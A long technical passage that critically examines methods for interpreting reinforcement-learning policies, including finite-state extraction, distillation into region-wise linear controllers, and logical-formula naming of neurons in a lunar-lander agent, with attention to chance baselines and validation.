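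In the version of the Pong machine that Koul and colleagues analyse, each of the three memory states corresponds to one action, and the current observation alone determines which state comes next. Grouping the game's states by memory state therefore gives the same three zones as grouping them by action.

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), including members of the same group, found that the merging step combined game scenes that look quite different to a person, because it preserves the machine's logic regardless of what the scenes mean. They went back to the larger machines and kept the decision points, which are the memory states where the next step depends on the observation. Then they removed branches one at a time and restored any whose removal lowered the score too much.

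No decision points remained in any of the seven Atari games. The policies could play a fixed sequence of moves just as well, because these versions of the games contain no randomness. The original Pong policy, for instance, chose between three loops based on tiny differences in the ball's starting position, but the choice did not affect the score. A network can thus divide its observations sharply even when the division does not improve its play.

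The results differed on tasks with random starts. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the machine shrank to two decision points, one of which switched to pushing right when the pole's velocity passed a clear threshold. People can name this region with a short description of the pole's velocity.

The lunar lander machines were hard to simplify. Danesh and colleagues extracted two, using different code lengths, with 1,426 and 1,389 memory states. Pruning left 184 and 230 decision points. Distance to the ground was the main factor at most of the decision points they examined, but horizontal and vertical velocity were the main factors at the first. The merging algorithm reduced the machines to 41 and 19 states, but the smaller machines scored lower. As with merged linear regions, the number of states depends on the researcher's settings, in this case the code length and the merging rule.

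### Copying a policy region by region

Distillation is another way to obtain regions. A researcher trains a simpler model to imitate the policy and then reads the simpler model. The method in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, from November 2025, builds a copy from linear controllers, each responsible for one part of the state space. It defines the parts as Voronoi cells: every cell has a centre, and each state belongs to the nearest centre. The procedure runs as follows:

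1. Start with one centre and one linear controller.
2. Let the original policy play an episode, and assign every state and action to the nearest centre.
3. Train each controller to reproduce the actions in its own cell.
4. At regular intervals, find places where a controller's average error is too high and the state is far enough from the centre. Make that state a new centre with a new controller.
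5. At longer or equal intervals, remove one of two neighbouring cells if their controllers have nearly the same weights.
6. Near the end, stop changing the cells and only train the controllers.

The study tested this on two tasks with two state variables each. In the first, an agent crosses a square to reach a goal while avoiding a pit in the middle. The displayed copy of the policy had 13 cells. Across 85 copies of the same policy, the average return was 12.7, compared with 16.6 for the original, and many of the bad runs ended in the pit. In the second task, a car has to rock to climb out of a valley. The displayed copy had 32 cells, and 40 copies averaged 93.53, compared with 93.48 for the original. The study doesn't report how often the copies chose the same actions as the original, so readers have to judge fidelity from returns.

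The second result looks like a perfect match, but it doesn't show that the network itself divides the task into 32 regions. Some copies reached returns of 94.68, while the original's never exceeded 93.62. Those copies must have acted differently, since the reward depends on how much force the car uses. As with the cloned HalfCheetah policies, similar returns don't imply similar partitions.

The cells also need not mark changes in behaviour. One is centred on position −0.592 at almost zero velocity, and its controller applies the force

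F = −0.375x + 3.004v − 1.205

Another is centred on position −0.463, also at almost zero velocity, with

F = 1.664x + 2.371v − 0.211

The formulas look very different, but each gives a force of about −0.98 at its own centre, which is nearly a full push to the left. Grouping states by action would put these two centres in the same group.

A copy made of separate pieces can closely match a policy that has no borders of its own. Suppose the policy's action is a = x² for x between 0 and 1, a curve whose slope changes at a constant rate. Ten straight lines on ten equal intervals can match it to within 0.00125. The copy would be almost as accurate if all the inner borders moved slightly, so we learn nothing about the policy from their exact positions. To attribute borders to the network, a researcher would have to show that repeated distillations put them in the same places and that the network's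 own response changes abruptly there.

Researchers also distill policies into decision trees, which test a series of conditions such as "y is below 0.3" and assign an action to each resulting region. If each test uses only one variable, the regions have readable limits, unlike Voronoi cells, whose shapes depend on where all the neighbouring centres lie. But such a tree produces readable limits whatever the network does, so they don't show that the network uses them. For example, if the policy switches engines along the slanted line x + 0.5·vx = 0, the tree approximates that line with a staircase of separate conditions on x and vx, which are easy to name but aren't in the network.

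## Naming neurons with logical formulas in the lunar-lander task

Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, match readable conditions with the network's own neurons instead of building a copy of the policy. For each neuron, they search for a logical formula that is true in states where the neuron is on and false where it is off. The claim about nameable regions comes from one of these formulas, which led them to conclude that the agent's internal representation "partitions the state space into distinct spatial zones".

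The paper first appeared in February 2025, and the time stamp on its online record suggests that the current version dates from 30 June 2026. The two versions name some neurons differently, which is useful evidence about the names.

### From image labels to formulas

The method has its roots in research on image classifiers. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a large set of images whose labels mark objects, parts, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. They ran the images through a trained network and recorded how strongly each channel responded at each position. A channel counted as on at the 0.5% of positions where it responded most. The researchers then compared those positions with the labelled area of every concept, using the Jaccard similarity:

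J = (positions where both are on) / (positions where at least one is on)

J is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Bau and colleagues called a channel a detector for a concept if J was above 0.04, a low threshold by the standards of the lander study.

They also tested whether single channels match nameable concepts better than arbitrary combinations of channels do. They replaced the 256 channels of one layer with 256 random mixtures of the same channels. The mixtures preserved all the information, so later layers could in principle have computed the same answers from them. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so single channels were far better matches in that network. Jiang and colleagues report no such test for the lander.

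This kind of search can only return names in its vocabulary. When Bau and colleagues merged labels from several collections, they dropped distinctions such as "left" and "top", so their search could not have named a channel "left" even if it responded to the left side of the image.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, enlarged the vocabulary for naming neurons by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The best single label for one channel in their image classifier was "bullring", which scored 0.05. A longer formula that also included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields scored 0.17 and showed that the channel responded to sports grounds in general. Across the layer, the average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten.

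Long formulas can be hard to interpret, however. One channel received the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas concluded that the channel detects vertical rails. The vocabulary had no label for these, so the search combined the labels of objects that have them. In other formulas, the concepts had nothing in common. Of 128 channels the researchers inspected by hand, 69% responded to some meaningful combination of concepts and 31% to at least some unrelated ones.

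Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Its neurons were ReLUs, so Mu and Andreas counted a neuron as on whenever its activation was above zero. They considered only neurons that were on in at least 5% of the examples. Jiang and colleagues use the same two rules for the lander.

### Cutting variables where the value changes

A lander's state is eight numbers, without the labels that images can come with, so the researchers needed atomic concepts before they could search for formulas. An atomic concept is a yes-or-no statement about one variable. The researchers designed these by hand in the first version of the paper, but in the current version an algorithm finds them from the agent's estimates of how well it is doing.

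The agent is a deep Q-network, and the algorithm takes the highest of its four outputs as the value V of a state. For each continuous variable, it tries possible thresholds and calculates how much each one reduces the variance of V:

reduction = Var(all) − [share below × Var(below) + share above × Var(above)]

Suppose the sample has four states at heights 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, with values 200, 200, 100 and 100. The values have a variance of 2,500. A cut between 0.4 and 0.8 puts the two 200s on one side and the two 100s on the other, so it removes all of the variance. A cut between 0.8 and 1.2 removes only 833, so the algorithm makes the first cut. It then cuts the resulting pieces in the same way.

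More pieces always fit the values at least as well, so the researchers looked for the point where further cuts stopped helping much. On a set of 10,000 states, that was at four intervals, and they used four for every continuous variable. The thresholds are as follows:

| Variable | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position x | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Vertical position y | 0.52 | 0.91 | 1.37 |
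| Horizontal velocity vx | −0.61 | −0.34 | 0.48 |
| Vertical velocity vy | −0.66 | −0.48 | 0.07 |
| Angle | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Angular velocity | 0.00 | 0.004 | 0.09 |

This improves on intervals chosen by hand, because nobody can pick the thresholds to suit the interpretation they prefer. Some thresholds also fall where a pilot might put them. For example, the highest threshold for vertical velocity is close to zero, the border between sinking and climbing.

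Jiang and colleagues call the third interval of vertical velocity "stable hovering", but its thresholds are −0.48 and 0.07, so it includes a craft falling at 3.6 units of length per second. The typical craft just after the start, described earlier, falls at less than a third of that speed.

The thresholds for x are lopsided: three intervals cover the area from just left of the pad's centre to the right edge of the screen, while one covers everything further left. The reward is symmetric between left and right, so the difference presumably comes from this agent's behaviour or from the sample of states. The interval from −0.02 to 0.12 may be where the agent usually lands.

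Cutting by value can also miss the places where behaviour changes. In the braking task, a craft at rest needs 2√|x| units of time to reach the target from either side. If the sample covers both sides equally, a cut at x = 0 leaves the same average value in each half, so it doesn't reduce the variance. Yet the best action for a craft at rest switches at x = 0 from a push right to a push left. A vocabulary based on value suits neurons that help to estimate the return, but it may lack the thresholds that matter for choosing an action.

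### How the search finds a formula

The network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The researchers analysed the last one, which feeds directly into the four estimated returns. They used 100,000 recorded transitions to build the vocabulary and a separate set of 10,000 states to match neurons with formulas.

The six continuous variables provide 24 intervals, and the two leg contacts bring the total to 26 atomic concepts. The search then builds formulas step by step:

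1. Start with the atomic concepts as candidates.
2. Join every candidate to every atomic concept with AND and with OR, and also form the negation of every candidate.
3. Calculate the Jaccard similarity between each new formula and the neuron.
4. Keep the ten best formulas as the next candidates, and repeat from step 2.

Each formula can contain at most five atomic concepts, and the result is the best formula found at any step. This procedure, called beam search, is fast because it drops most candidates early and scores only about three thousand formulas. Even without negations, there are about 190 million ways to write five of the 26 concepts in a row with AND or OR between them, although many of these formulas are equivalent.

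Beam search can therefore miss a formula whose first parts score poorly on their own. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) point out that it isn't guaranteed to find the best formula. At a machine-learning conference in 2026, they reported that up to 40% of the explanations from earlier methods were not the best available. They tested other networks, so the figure doesn't carry over to the lander, but two formulas with nearly equal scores there could easily swap ranks.

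Allowing so many formulas also makes neurons look more specialized. In the image classifier that Mu and Andreas studied, 42% of single-concept names belonged to just one channel, compared with 97% of three-concept names. Some of that increase may reflect real differences between channels, but having more names to choose from also makes two channels with slightly different responses less likely to receive the same name.

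### Three neurons and their names

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the results for the lander with three neurons. The formulas below use the thresholds from their table:

| Neuron | Similarity | The formula is true when | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.984 | both legs touch the ground | ground contact detector |
| 41 | 0.999 | the right leg is off the ground and either angular velocity is at most 0.00 or vx is between −0.34 and 0.48; or vx is above 0.48; or y is above 1.37 | altitude-velocity composite detector |
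| 9 | 0.840 | the left leg touches the ground or x is at most −0.02, and y is at most 1.37 | low-altitude left region monitor |

Neuron 19 has the most convincing name of the three. Its formula has only two terms, both network inputs, and the neuron's activation is about 7.9 when both legs are down. An inspector could use the name without knowing the thresholds. But the name describes an event rather than a place, since the legs can touch down anywhere along the ground.

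Neuron 41 has the highest score and the most complicated formula. Jiang and colleagues interpret it as a sign of "high energy", with energy coming from either height or speed. It is easier to see what the formula means by working out when it is false. This happens in two situations, both with y at most 1.37 and vx at most 0.48:

- The right leg is on the ground.
- The right leg is off the ground, but the craft is drifting left at 1.7 units per second or more and its angular velocity is positive.

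A craft hanging motionless just above the pad has hardly any energy, but the formula is true because the craft is in neither situation. The formula is false for a craft at y = 1.3 drifting left with vx = −1 while turning in the positive direction, even though that craft has plenty of height and speed, so "high energy" does not match the formula in either case.

"Airborne" works much better, and "right leg off the ground" is better still, because the formula is usually true when only the left leg has touched down. The second situation is still an exception. If it is rare in the sample, "right leg off the ground" alone would score almost as well as the whole formula. Jiang and colleagues don't give the scores of shorter formulas, which would show whether it does. Mu and Andreas did plot scores against formula length for their networks.

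The score of 0.999 means that the neuron and the formula disagree in at most about 15 of the 10,000 states. This is a very close match, but a close match is easier to get when the neuron is on and the formula is true in most states. A neuron that is on for nearly the whole flight also can't have much influence on which engine fires just by being on. Yet Jiang and colleagues list neuron 41 among the top three contributors to firing the left engine. If it affects that choice during flight, the effect must come mostly from how strongly it is on, which the method ignores.

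### How low and how far left is neuron 9?

The claim about spatial zones is based on neuron 9. Jiang and colleagues describe its first position term as the "far-left region" and its altitude term as "non-peak altitude". They conclude that the neuron is on when the lander is in the lower-left quadrant.

The "far-left region" contains every state with x below −0.02. It covers 49% of the stated range of x, almost the whole left half, and begins a fifth of a unit of length from the centre of the pad. The vocabulary has no threshold further left, so the search could not distinguish a craft near the left edge from one slightly left of centre.

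The altitude term is even less restrictive. The text puts the cut at y = 0.91, which would leave the lower 61% of the stated range. But in the table, 0.91 is the second threshold for y. The term in the formula excludes the fourth interval, which starts at the third threshold, 1.37, and this leaves 91% of the range. The text also uses 0.91 for neuron 41, so this isn't a single misprint. Either the text or the table must be wrong about these formulas.

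If the table is right, "not above 1.37" means little more than "not in the first moments of the episode", so the formula has almost nothing to do with the craft being low. The typical craft is at y = 1.407 just after the start, and at its initial speed it sinks past 1.37 in about a fifth of a second.

The leg term also makes the zone less spatial. The formula joins the leg and position terms with OR, so it is true even for a craft that has its left leg on the ground well to the right of the pad, although the paper describes the leg term as extending the neuron's activity to ground contact within the left region. Read literally, the whole formula means "left of the pad or standing on the left leg, at any time after the start".

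With a score of 0.840, the neuron could also depend on other variables, since neuron and formula disagree in 16% of the states where at least one of them is on. The earlier example neuron, with z = −x − 0.5·vx, is on when the craft is about to be left of the pad. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and vx, independently, between −0.5 and 0.5, the positional name "left of the pad" has a Jaccard similarity of 0.88 with this neuron. If x ranges only from −0.5 to 0.5, the similarity is 0.78. So a score of 0.84 is about what a positional name might get for a neuron that also depends on speed. The researchers could test for this by checking whether, in most of the mismatched states, the craft is near the border and moving quickly towards or away from it.

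Even if the reading of neuron 9 were exact, it would not show that the policy divides its state space into zones. The current version describes neuron 5, discussed below, mainly by the condition that x is above 0.23. The strip from x = −0.02 to 0.23 therefore belongs to neither neuron's zone, except when the left leg is down. Other neurons might fill that gap, but the paper discusses only four of the layer's 64 neurons in detail. One neuron with a nameable region on the left is evidence that the network contains information about the left side, which any successful lander needs.

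### One network, two sets of names

In the first version of the paper, neuron 19 responds when either leg is on the ground, while in the current version it responds only when both are. The difference matters to an inspector because a craft touching down on one leg may still tip over.

The sample may have contained too few states with exactly one leg down to decide between the two readings. If both legs were down in 2,000 of the sampled states and exactly one leg was down in 40, "either leg" and "both legs" would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.98. A neuron that matched one of them almost perfectly would also match the other very well, so the choice between them would depend on those 40 states.

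The description of neuron 41 changed more. The first version presents it as a unit for attitude, the craft's orientation, while the current version treats it as a unit for altitude and speed. These would be quite different functions in a controller.

Both versions seem to describe the same network, although the obvious explanation for the differences between them would be that Jiang and colleagues trained a new one for the revision. In an experiment on neuron 5, both versions report activations of 4.00 before a change to the state and −4.48 after it. A newly trained network would start from different random weights, so its neuron 5 would be very unlikely to produce the same two numbers. However, the researchers could also have kept the old example while using a new network for the other neurons.

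If the network is the same, its neurons behave as they did in February 2025, and only the method of naming them has changed. The vocabulary now uses intervals chosen by value instead of by hand, and the sample of states may also have changed. In that case, the names "attitude" and "altitude and speed" would both approximate a single region of the state space, perhaps one with slanted boundaries that neither vocabulary can express. As with the channel for vertical rails, the search would have combined several terms because the vocabulary lacked a single term that fit.

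### Moving the lander across the pad

Jiang and colleagues went beyond matching and tested whether a formula can predict what happens when the state changes. They chose neuron 5 because it has the largest influence on firing the left engine. The test started from this state:

- x = 0.27 and y = 0.26
- vx = −0.13 and vy = −0.30
- angle 0.13 and angular velocity −0.04
- both legs off the ground

The pre-activation of neuron 5 was 4.00, and the agent fired the left engine. The researchers then changed only x, setting it to −0.24, which moved the craft about five units of length to the left. The pre-activation dropped to −4.48, which switched the neuron off, and the agent fired the main engine instead.

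The current version names neuron 5 mainly by its position term, "x is above 0.23". That condition is true at x = 0.27 and false at x = −0.24, so the prediction is correct. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the neuron is a "spatial trigger" for correcting the craft's course from the right.

In the first version, the same neuron had a different formula. It was true if the angle was between 0.15 and 1. Otherwise, it was true if all of these conditions held:

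- x is not between −0.25 and 0
- the angle is not between −1 and −0.15
- vx is between −0.4 and 0.2, or x is between 0.25 and 0.4

At x = 0.27, all three conditions hold, so the formula is true. At x = −0.24, the first condition fails, and the angle of 0.13 is just too small to make the formula true by itself. The first version therefore predicts the result equally well, although it describes a neuron that also depends on tilt and speed. Because both formulas pass this test, we can't use it to determine which one is right.

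Other positions would have separated them. The last column below shows what would happen if the pre-activation changed along a straight line through the two measured values:

| x, with everything else fixed | First formula | "x above 0.23" | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | on | on | 4.00 (measured) |
| 0.10 | on | off | about 1.2, on |
| −0.24 | off | off | −4.48 (measured) |
| −0.50 | on | off | about −8.8, off |

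At x = 0.10 and x = −0.50, the two formulas make opposite predictions. Tilting the craft slightly would also distinguish them. At x = −0.24 with an angle of 0.16, the first formula is true, but "x above 0.23" is still false.

The straight line agrees with the first formula at 0.10 and with the second at −0.50, so if the neuron behaves like this, neither formula is right. The pre-activation falls by 8.48 over a distance of 0.51, or about 16.6 per unit of x. It therefore reaches zero at

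x = 0.27 − 4.00/16.6 ≈ 0.03

which is almost at the centre of the pad and well short of 0.23. At x = 0.23, the pre-activation would still be about 3.3.

Neuron 5 is in the third hidden layer, so its response can bend wherever an earlier neuron switches on or off, and the true crossing could be elsewhere. But for the crossing to be at 0.23, the pre-activation would have to fall from 4.00 to zero over a distance of 0.04, then by a further 4.48 over the next 0.47. The first stretch would be about ten times as steep as the second on average. A simpler description that fits both measurements is that, at this speed and tilt, the neuron is on when the craft is right of the pad.

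The researchers could easily check this by varying x from −1 to 1 in small steps, recording the pre-activation at each step, and repeating this at several speeds and angles. If the crossing always stayed at the same x, the boundary would be spatial, and its position would replace the threshold borrowed from the value estimates. If the crossing moved with speed, as it would in the earlier example, the name should include speed.

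The change of engine is weaker evidence about neuron 5 than it appears, because every neuron in the first layer receives x. Moving the craft therefore also changes many other activations, any of which could have altered the decision. Clamping neuron 5 while keeping the craft in place would isolate the neuron's effect. Mu and Andreas warn against treating explanations of this kind as causal proof that a network encodes a concept.

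### A card game with no thresholds to choose

Jiang and colleagues also tried their method on Blackjack, where many of these difficulties do not arise. The player tries to get close to 21 without going over. The state consists of the player's sum, the dealer's visible card and whether the player has an ace that can count as 11. These are whole numbers or yes-or-no facts, so each possible sum or card can be its own atomic concept. The player has only two actions, taking another card ("hit") or stopping ("stick").

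The formulas are mostly lists of neighbouring numbers, and they make sense as parts of a strategy:

| Neuron | Similarity | The formula is true when | Weight to "stick" | Weight to "hit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.92 | the player has 17 to 21 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 17 | 0.89 | the dealer shows 7 to 10 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 6 | 0.89 | the player does not have 9, 10 or 11 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| 13 | 0.79 | the player has 6 to 10 | −0.81 | −0.35 |

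Only the difference between the two weights affects the choice. Neuron 28 raises the estimate for "stick" more than the estimate for "hit", so it favours stopping on a high sum. Neuron 17 lowers "stick" more, so it favours another card when the dealer is strong. When the researchers changed the dealer's card from 9 to 5 and left the player's sum at 15, neuron 17 switched off and the agent went from "hit" to "stick", a distinction that experienced players also make.

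This is good evidence that single neurons in a small policy can have short, useful names. The regions are parts of a state space, not physical places, and the thresholds are whole numbers from the game. It also shows that a good formula doesn't guarantee a good interpretation. Neuron 60, with a score of 0.60, is on roughly when the player has 20 or 21 without a usable ace and the dealer shows a ten. Only a dealer total of 21 beats a hand of 20, yet Jiang and colleagues describe these as "almost-lost situations" because the neuron lowers the estimates for both "hit" and "stick". It lowers "hit" by more, which is sensible because another card would almost certainly take the player over 21.

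### A network chosen for its score

Jiang and colleagues trained lander networks of different sizes, all of which solved the task, and compared the average Jaccard similarity of their neurons. The average fell steadily as the layers became wider, and three layers gave better matches than other depths. The researchers therefore used a small network, with three layers of 64 neurons, for the rest of the study.

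A small network on a task with known physics is a reasonable place to show what the method can do because people can check the explanations. But the findings come from a network selected for having neurons that are easy to name. Wider networks landed about as well even though their neurons matched the formulas less closely, so good control does not depend on a close match.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that wider networks spread knowledge of the task over more neurons. That would explain the falling scores, but they didn't test it directly. Neurons in a wider layer might instead have regions that are just as compact but need a different vocabulary to describe them, or they might be active less often, which also affects the Jaccard similarity.

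Bau and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in image classifiers. When they tripled the width of the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels, the network had many more detectors, which covered more distinct concepts, and its accuracy was similar. Widening the layer to 2,048 channels did not add significantly more concepts. They had also replaced the layers after it, so width was not the only difference.

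The two results are compatible, because one is an average and the other is a count. If 20 of 64 neurons match a concept well in one layer and 40 of 256 do in a wider layer, the number of good matches has doubled while their share has fallen from 31% to 16%. A wide lander network could likewise contain more nameable neurons than the one in the study, along with many others that have no short name. But the average score would also fall if every neuron became a little harder to name. We would need the scores of all the neurons at each width to tell which had happened.

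## Telling a real match from a chance match

Jiang and colleagues report scores of 0.984, 0.999 and 0.840 for the three lander neurons they illustrate. Whether these are high depends on how often each neuron is on. A description that is true in every state, such as "the craft has a position", can't distinguish the states where a neuron is on from those where it is off. But if the neuron is on in 95% of the recorded states, its Jaccard similarity with that description is still 0.95, because the neuron is on and the description is true in 95% of the states, and at least one of these holds in all of them.

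### The score that chance gives

Suppose a neuron is on in a share p of the states, a description is true in a share q, and the two are unrelated. Both hold in a share pq. At least one holds in a share p + q − pq, because adding p and q counts the overlap twice. The score to expect by chance is therefore

J = pq / (p + q − pq)

| Neuron on and description true, each in | Chance score | Score of an always-true description |
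|---|---|---|
| 95% of states | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.05 |

For a given neuron, the chance score rises with q and is highest when the description is always true. A search that finds no relevant description will therefore tend to return a broad one.

This also explains how 0.04 could be a respectable score for the image classifiers that Bau and colleagues studied, where each channel counted as on at only 0.5% of positions. Such a channel would score about 0.005 by chance on a concept that covers 5% of positions, and at most 0.1 even if it responded only inside the labelled areas. A score of 0.04 is almost nine times the chance level, whereas a lander neuron that is on 90% of the time can score 0.82 with an irrelevant concept.

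Jiang and colleagues excluded rarely active neurons but set no upper limit on activity, so their filter removes the neurons with the lowest chance scores and keeps those with the highest. They don't report a chance level or each neuron's firing rate (the share of states in which it is on).

One simple correction is to calculate how much of the distance between the always-true score and a perfect score the formula covers:

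(J − p) / (1 − p)

This gives 0.82 for a score of 0.84 if the neuron is on in 10% of the states, but only 0.20 if it is on in 80%. If it is on in 84%, the formula does no better than a statement that is always true.

Whether neuron 41's score of 0.999 reflects a real match depends on how often the neuron fires. If it is off in only 10 of the 10,000 states, a statement that is always true also scores 0.999. If it is off in 500, the formula must be right about nearly all of those too, because a score of 0.999 allows only about ten errors in total. The Jaccard similarity for the "off" states would then be about 0.98, which is an excellent match. Scoring the "off" states separately is a quick check for any neuron that is usually on.

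### Which scores detect a wrong description

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 scores that researchers use, or could use, to judge descriptions of neurons. It applies two sanity checks, each starting from a description that fits the neuron. The missing-labels test makes the description too narrow by randomly deleting half of the cases in which it is true. The extra-labels test makes the description too broad by making it true in randomly chosen further cases until it holds twice as often. A reliable score should fall in both tests. A score passes if it falls for more than 90% of neurons, both in real vision and language models and in simulations.

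In their example, a neuron that responds to pets is tested on six pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of the neuron's "on" cases that the description covers, and it is perfect for both "pet" and "animal". Precision is the share of the description's cases in which the neuron is on, and it is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Jaccard similarity is highest for the right description, "pet", at 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

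Five scores passed both tests: Jaccard similarity, the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. The F1 score equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity, so the two always rank descriptions in the same order. Plain accuracy failed because when a neuron is rarely on, the neuron and the description are both off in most cases, which keeps accuracy high even if the description is wrong.

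Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score. The tests show whether a score falls when a good description gets worse, but not whether 0.84 is high or whether it means the same for two neurons with different firing rates. The simulated neurons were on in between 0.01% and 49.9% of cases, so none was on most of the time. If a neuron is on in 95% of cases, a description that fits every case has a Jaccard similarity only 0.05 lower than a perfect description, so a reader could easily miss the error.

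Correlation handles this better, because its expected value is zero for an unrelated description whatever the firing rates. It also accounts for how strongly the neuron is on. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested neurons whose function was known, measuring how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation came first, averaging 0.88 out of a perfect 1, compared with 0.81 for the Jaccard similarity. Most of these neurons were in output layers, though, and hidden neurons may behave differently. Cosine similarity came second, but it failed almost completely when the researchers added 1 to every activation, a change that the biases of the next layer could cancel.

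### Faint activations and default labels

Jiang and colleagues count a neuron as on whenever its activation is above zero, which treats weak and strong responses alike. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) separate weak from strong responses by sorting the nonzero activations of each channel in an image classifier into five ranges. They then search for a formula of three concepts for each range.

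The weakest range had the highest average score, 0.27, while the strongest had 0.09. But the formulas for the weakest range were mostly lists such as "black or blue or grey", which match some part of almost every image, and the same few lists came up for many channels. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, it gave all five ranges formulas of this kind. They therefore treat such formulas as default labels, which the search returns when activations have no specific meaning. In a sample of 128 channels, 93% of the weakest ranges had default labels and none of the strongest did.

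The chance formula predicts this shift toward broad descriptions. It also suggests testing the lander result by repeating the search with only the strongest third of a neuron's activations. If "left of the pad" still fits, the name is more convincing. If the strongest activations come mainly from craft that are moving left quickly, the name should mention speed.

### Searching until something fits

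The published formulas are the winners of a search, and a winner's score usually includes some luck. The earlier figure of 190 million possible lander formulas lets a concept appear more than once. La Rosa and Gilpin use a stricter count in which no concept appears twice. With n concepts and c connectives, the number of formulas with k terms is

cᵏ⁻¹ × n × (n − 1) × … × (n − k + 1)

The lander has 129 million possible formulas of one to five terms, although many still mean the same thing. Beam search scores only about three thousand of them, but it builds on its best candidates, so it is more likely to find a chance match than a random draw of three thousand formulas.

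How much luck can add depends on the number of states. Suppose a neuron is on in half of them, and every formula is true in half of them and unrelated to the neuron. A single formula scores 0.33 on average. The best of many would score roughly as follows, if the formulas were independent of each other:

| Independent states | Best of 3,000 formulas | Best of 190 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
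| 50 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Real formulas overlap, which lowers these figures somewhat. With 10,000 independent states, then, luck would hardly matter. But successive states in an episode are nearly identical, because the craft moves only a little between one step and the next. If the correlation between one value and the next is ρ, and it fades at a constant rate over longer gaps, n successive values determine an average about as precisely as

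n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.99, 10,000 states are worth about 50. Jiang and colleagues don't describe how they drew their states. If they recorded whole episodes, the second row of the table may be closer to the truth than the first.

The usual remedy is to search for matches on one set of states and score the best match on another. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this separation necessary for sound evaluation. Jiang and colleagues built their vocabulary on separate states but don't mention another set for checking the formulas. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, had already criticized Mu and Andreas for not validating their formulas.

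For the lander, the researcher should hold out whole episodes. If they hold out single states at random, the search will have used a very similar state, from a moment earlier or later in the same episode, for nearly every one. A formula can then seem to work on new data when it has only been tested on near copies of the data used to find it.

Shuffling the states one by one makes the chance level too low, because it breaks up the long runs in which a neuron stays on or off. Pairing the neuron's activations from one episode with the states from another, then rerunning the whole search, gives a better estimate. Since most landings start high and end low, this comparison also shows how much of the score comes from the usual order of events.

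#### Would a perfect search help?

Under its assumptions, La Rosa and Gilpin's November 2025 method is guaranteed to find the best formula. For each partial formula, it estimates the highest and lowest scores that adding more concepts could produce. It discards a partial formula if its highest estimated score is below a score that another formula is sure to reach.

The researchers tested this on neurons from three image classifiers, using labels that often overlap. Beam search returned a non-optimal formula for 9% of the neurons in ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. The differences in score were small. Among the ResNet neurons where the two searches disagreed, the average score was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the optimal method.

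Sometimes two formulas with different meanings scored the same. Beam search described one neuron as responding to a ball pit or a flower, but not in a dining room. The optimal method applied the dining-room exception only to flowers. The scores were equal because no image showed a ball pit in a dining room, so the data could not test whether the exception should apply to ball pits. For the lander, "both legs down" and "both legs down and upright" would score the same if it never stood at an angle in the recorded states.

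For a vocabulary as small as the lander's, a computer could check all 129 million formulas. Comparing 64 states at a time, it would need about 20 billion operations per neuron, which would take minutes. This would ensure that the search hadn't missed a better formula. But the best of 129 million formulas is more likely to fit by luck than the best of a few thousand, so a more thorough search makes it more important to test the match on held-out episodes.

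### Good scores from random weights

A formula can score far above chance on held-out states even if the neuron has learned nothing. The chance level is the score expected if the neuron and the formula were unrelated, but every first-layer neuron is a function of the state variables, even before training.

Return to the craft on a rail, with position x and velocity v. Suppose the states are spread equally in all directions around x = 0 and v = 0, and a neuron has random weights and no bias. Its boundary is a line through the centre at a random angle. There are four names available: "right of the target", "left of the target", "moving right" and "moving left". If the neuron's boundary makes an angle of θ degrees with that of the closest name, their Jaccard similarity is

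J = (180 − θ) / (180 + θ)

The angle to the closest name is at most 45 degrees, so the score is at least 0.6. It averages 0.79, compared with 0.33 for an unrelated description. With six such variables, the best single-variable name would still score about 0.6 on average, and joining several terms could raise that score.

An untrained network with the same layers is a more demanding baseline than chance, because units in untrained networks can look surprisingly meaningful, including some that respond to places. The researcher should feed it the states that the trained agent visited, because an untrained agent's own states would come mostly from crashes. The researcher should also use the same vocabulary and search, and compare each trained neuron with untrained ones that have similar firing rates. Jiang and colleagues report no such comparison. Without one, even an accurate formula doesn't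 show that training created the match.

### Any region has a name if the name can be long enough

Any set of recorded states has a description, since a researcher could simply list the states. The lander vocabulary divides the state space into 4⁶ × 2² = 16,384 cells, and a long enough formula can pick out any collection of them. La Rosa and Gilpin point out that the best achievable score would approach 1 if explanations had no length limit. In the lander, the best score could level off slightly below 1, because one cell may contain both states where the neuron is on and states where it is off.

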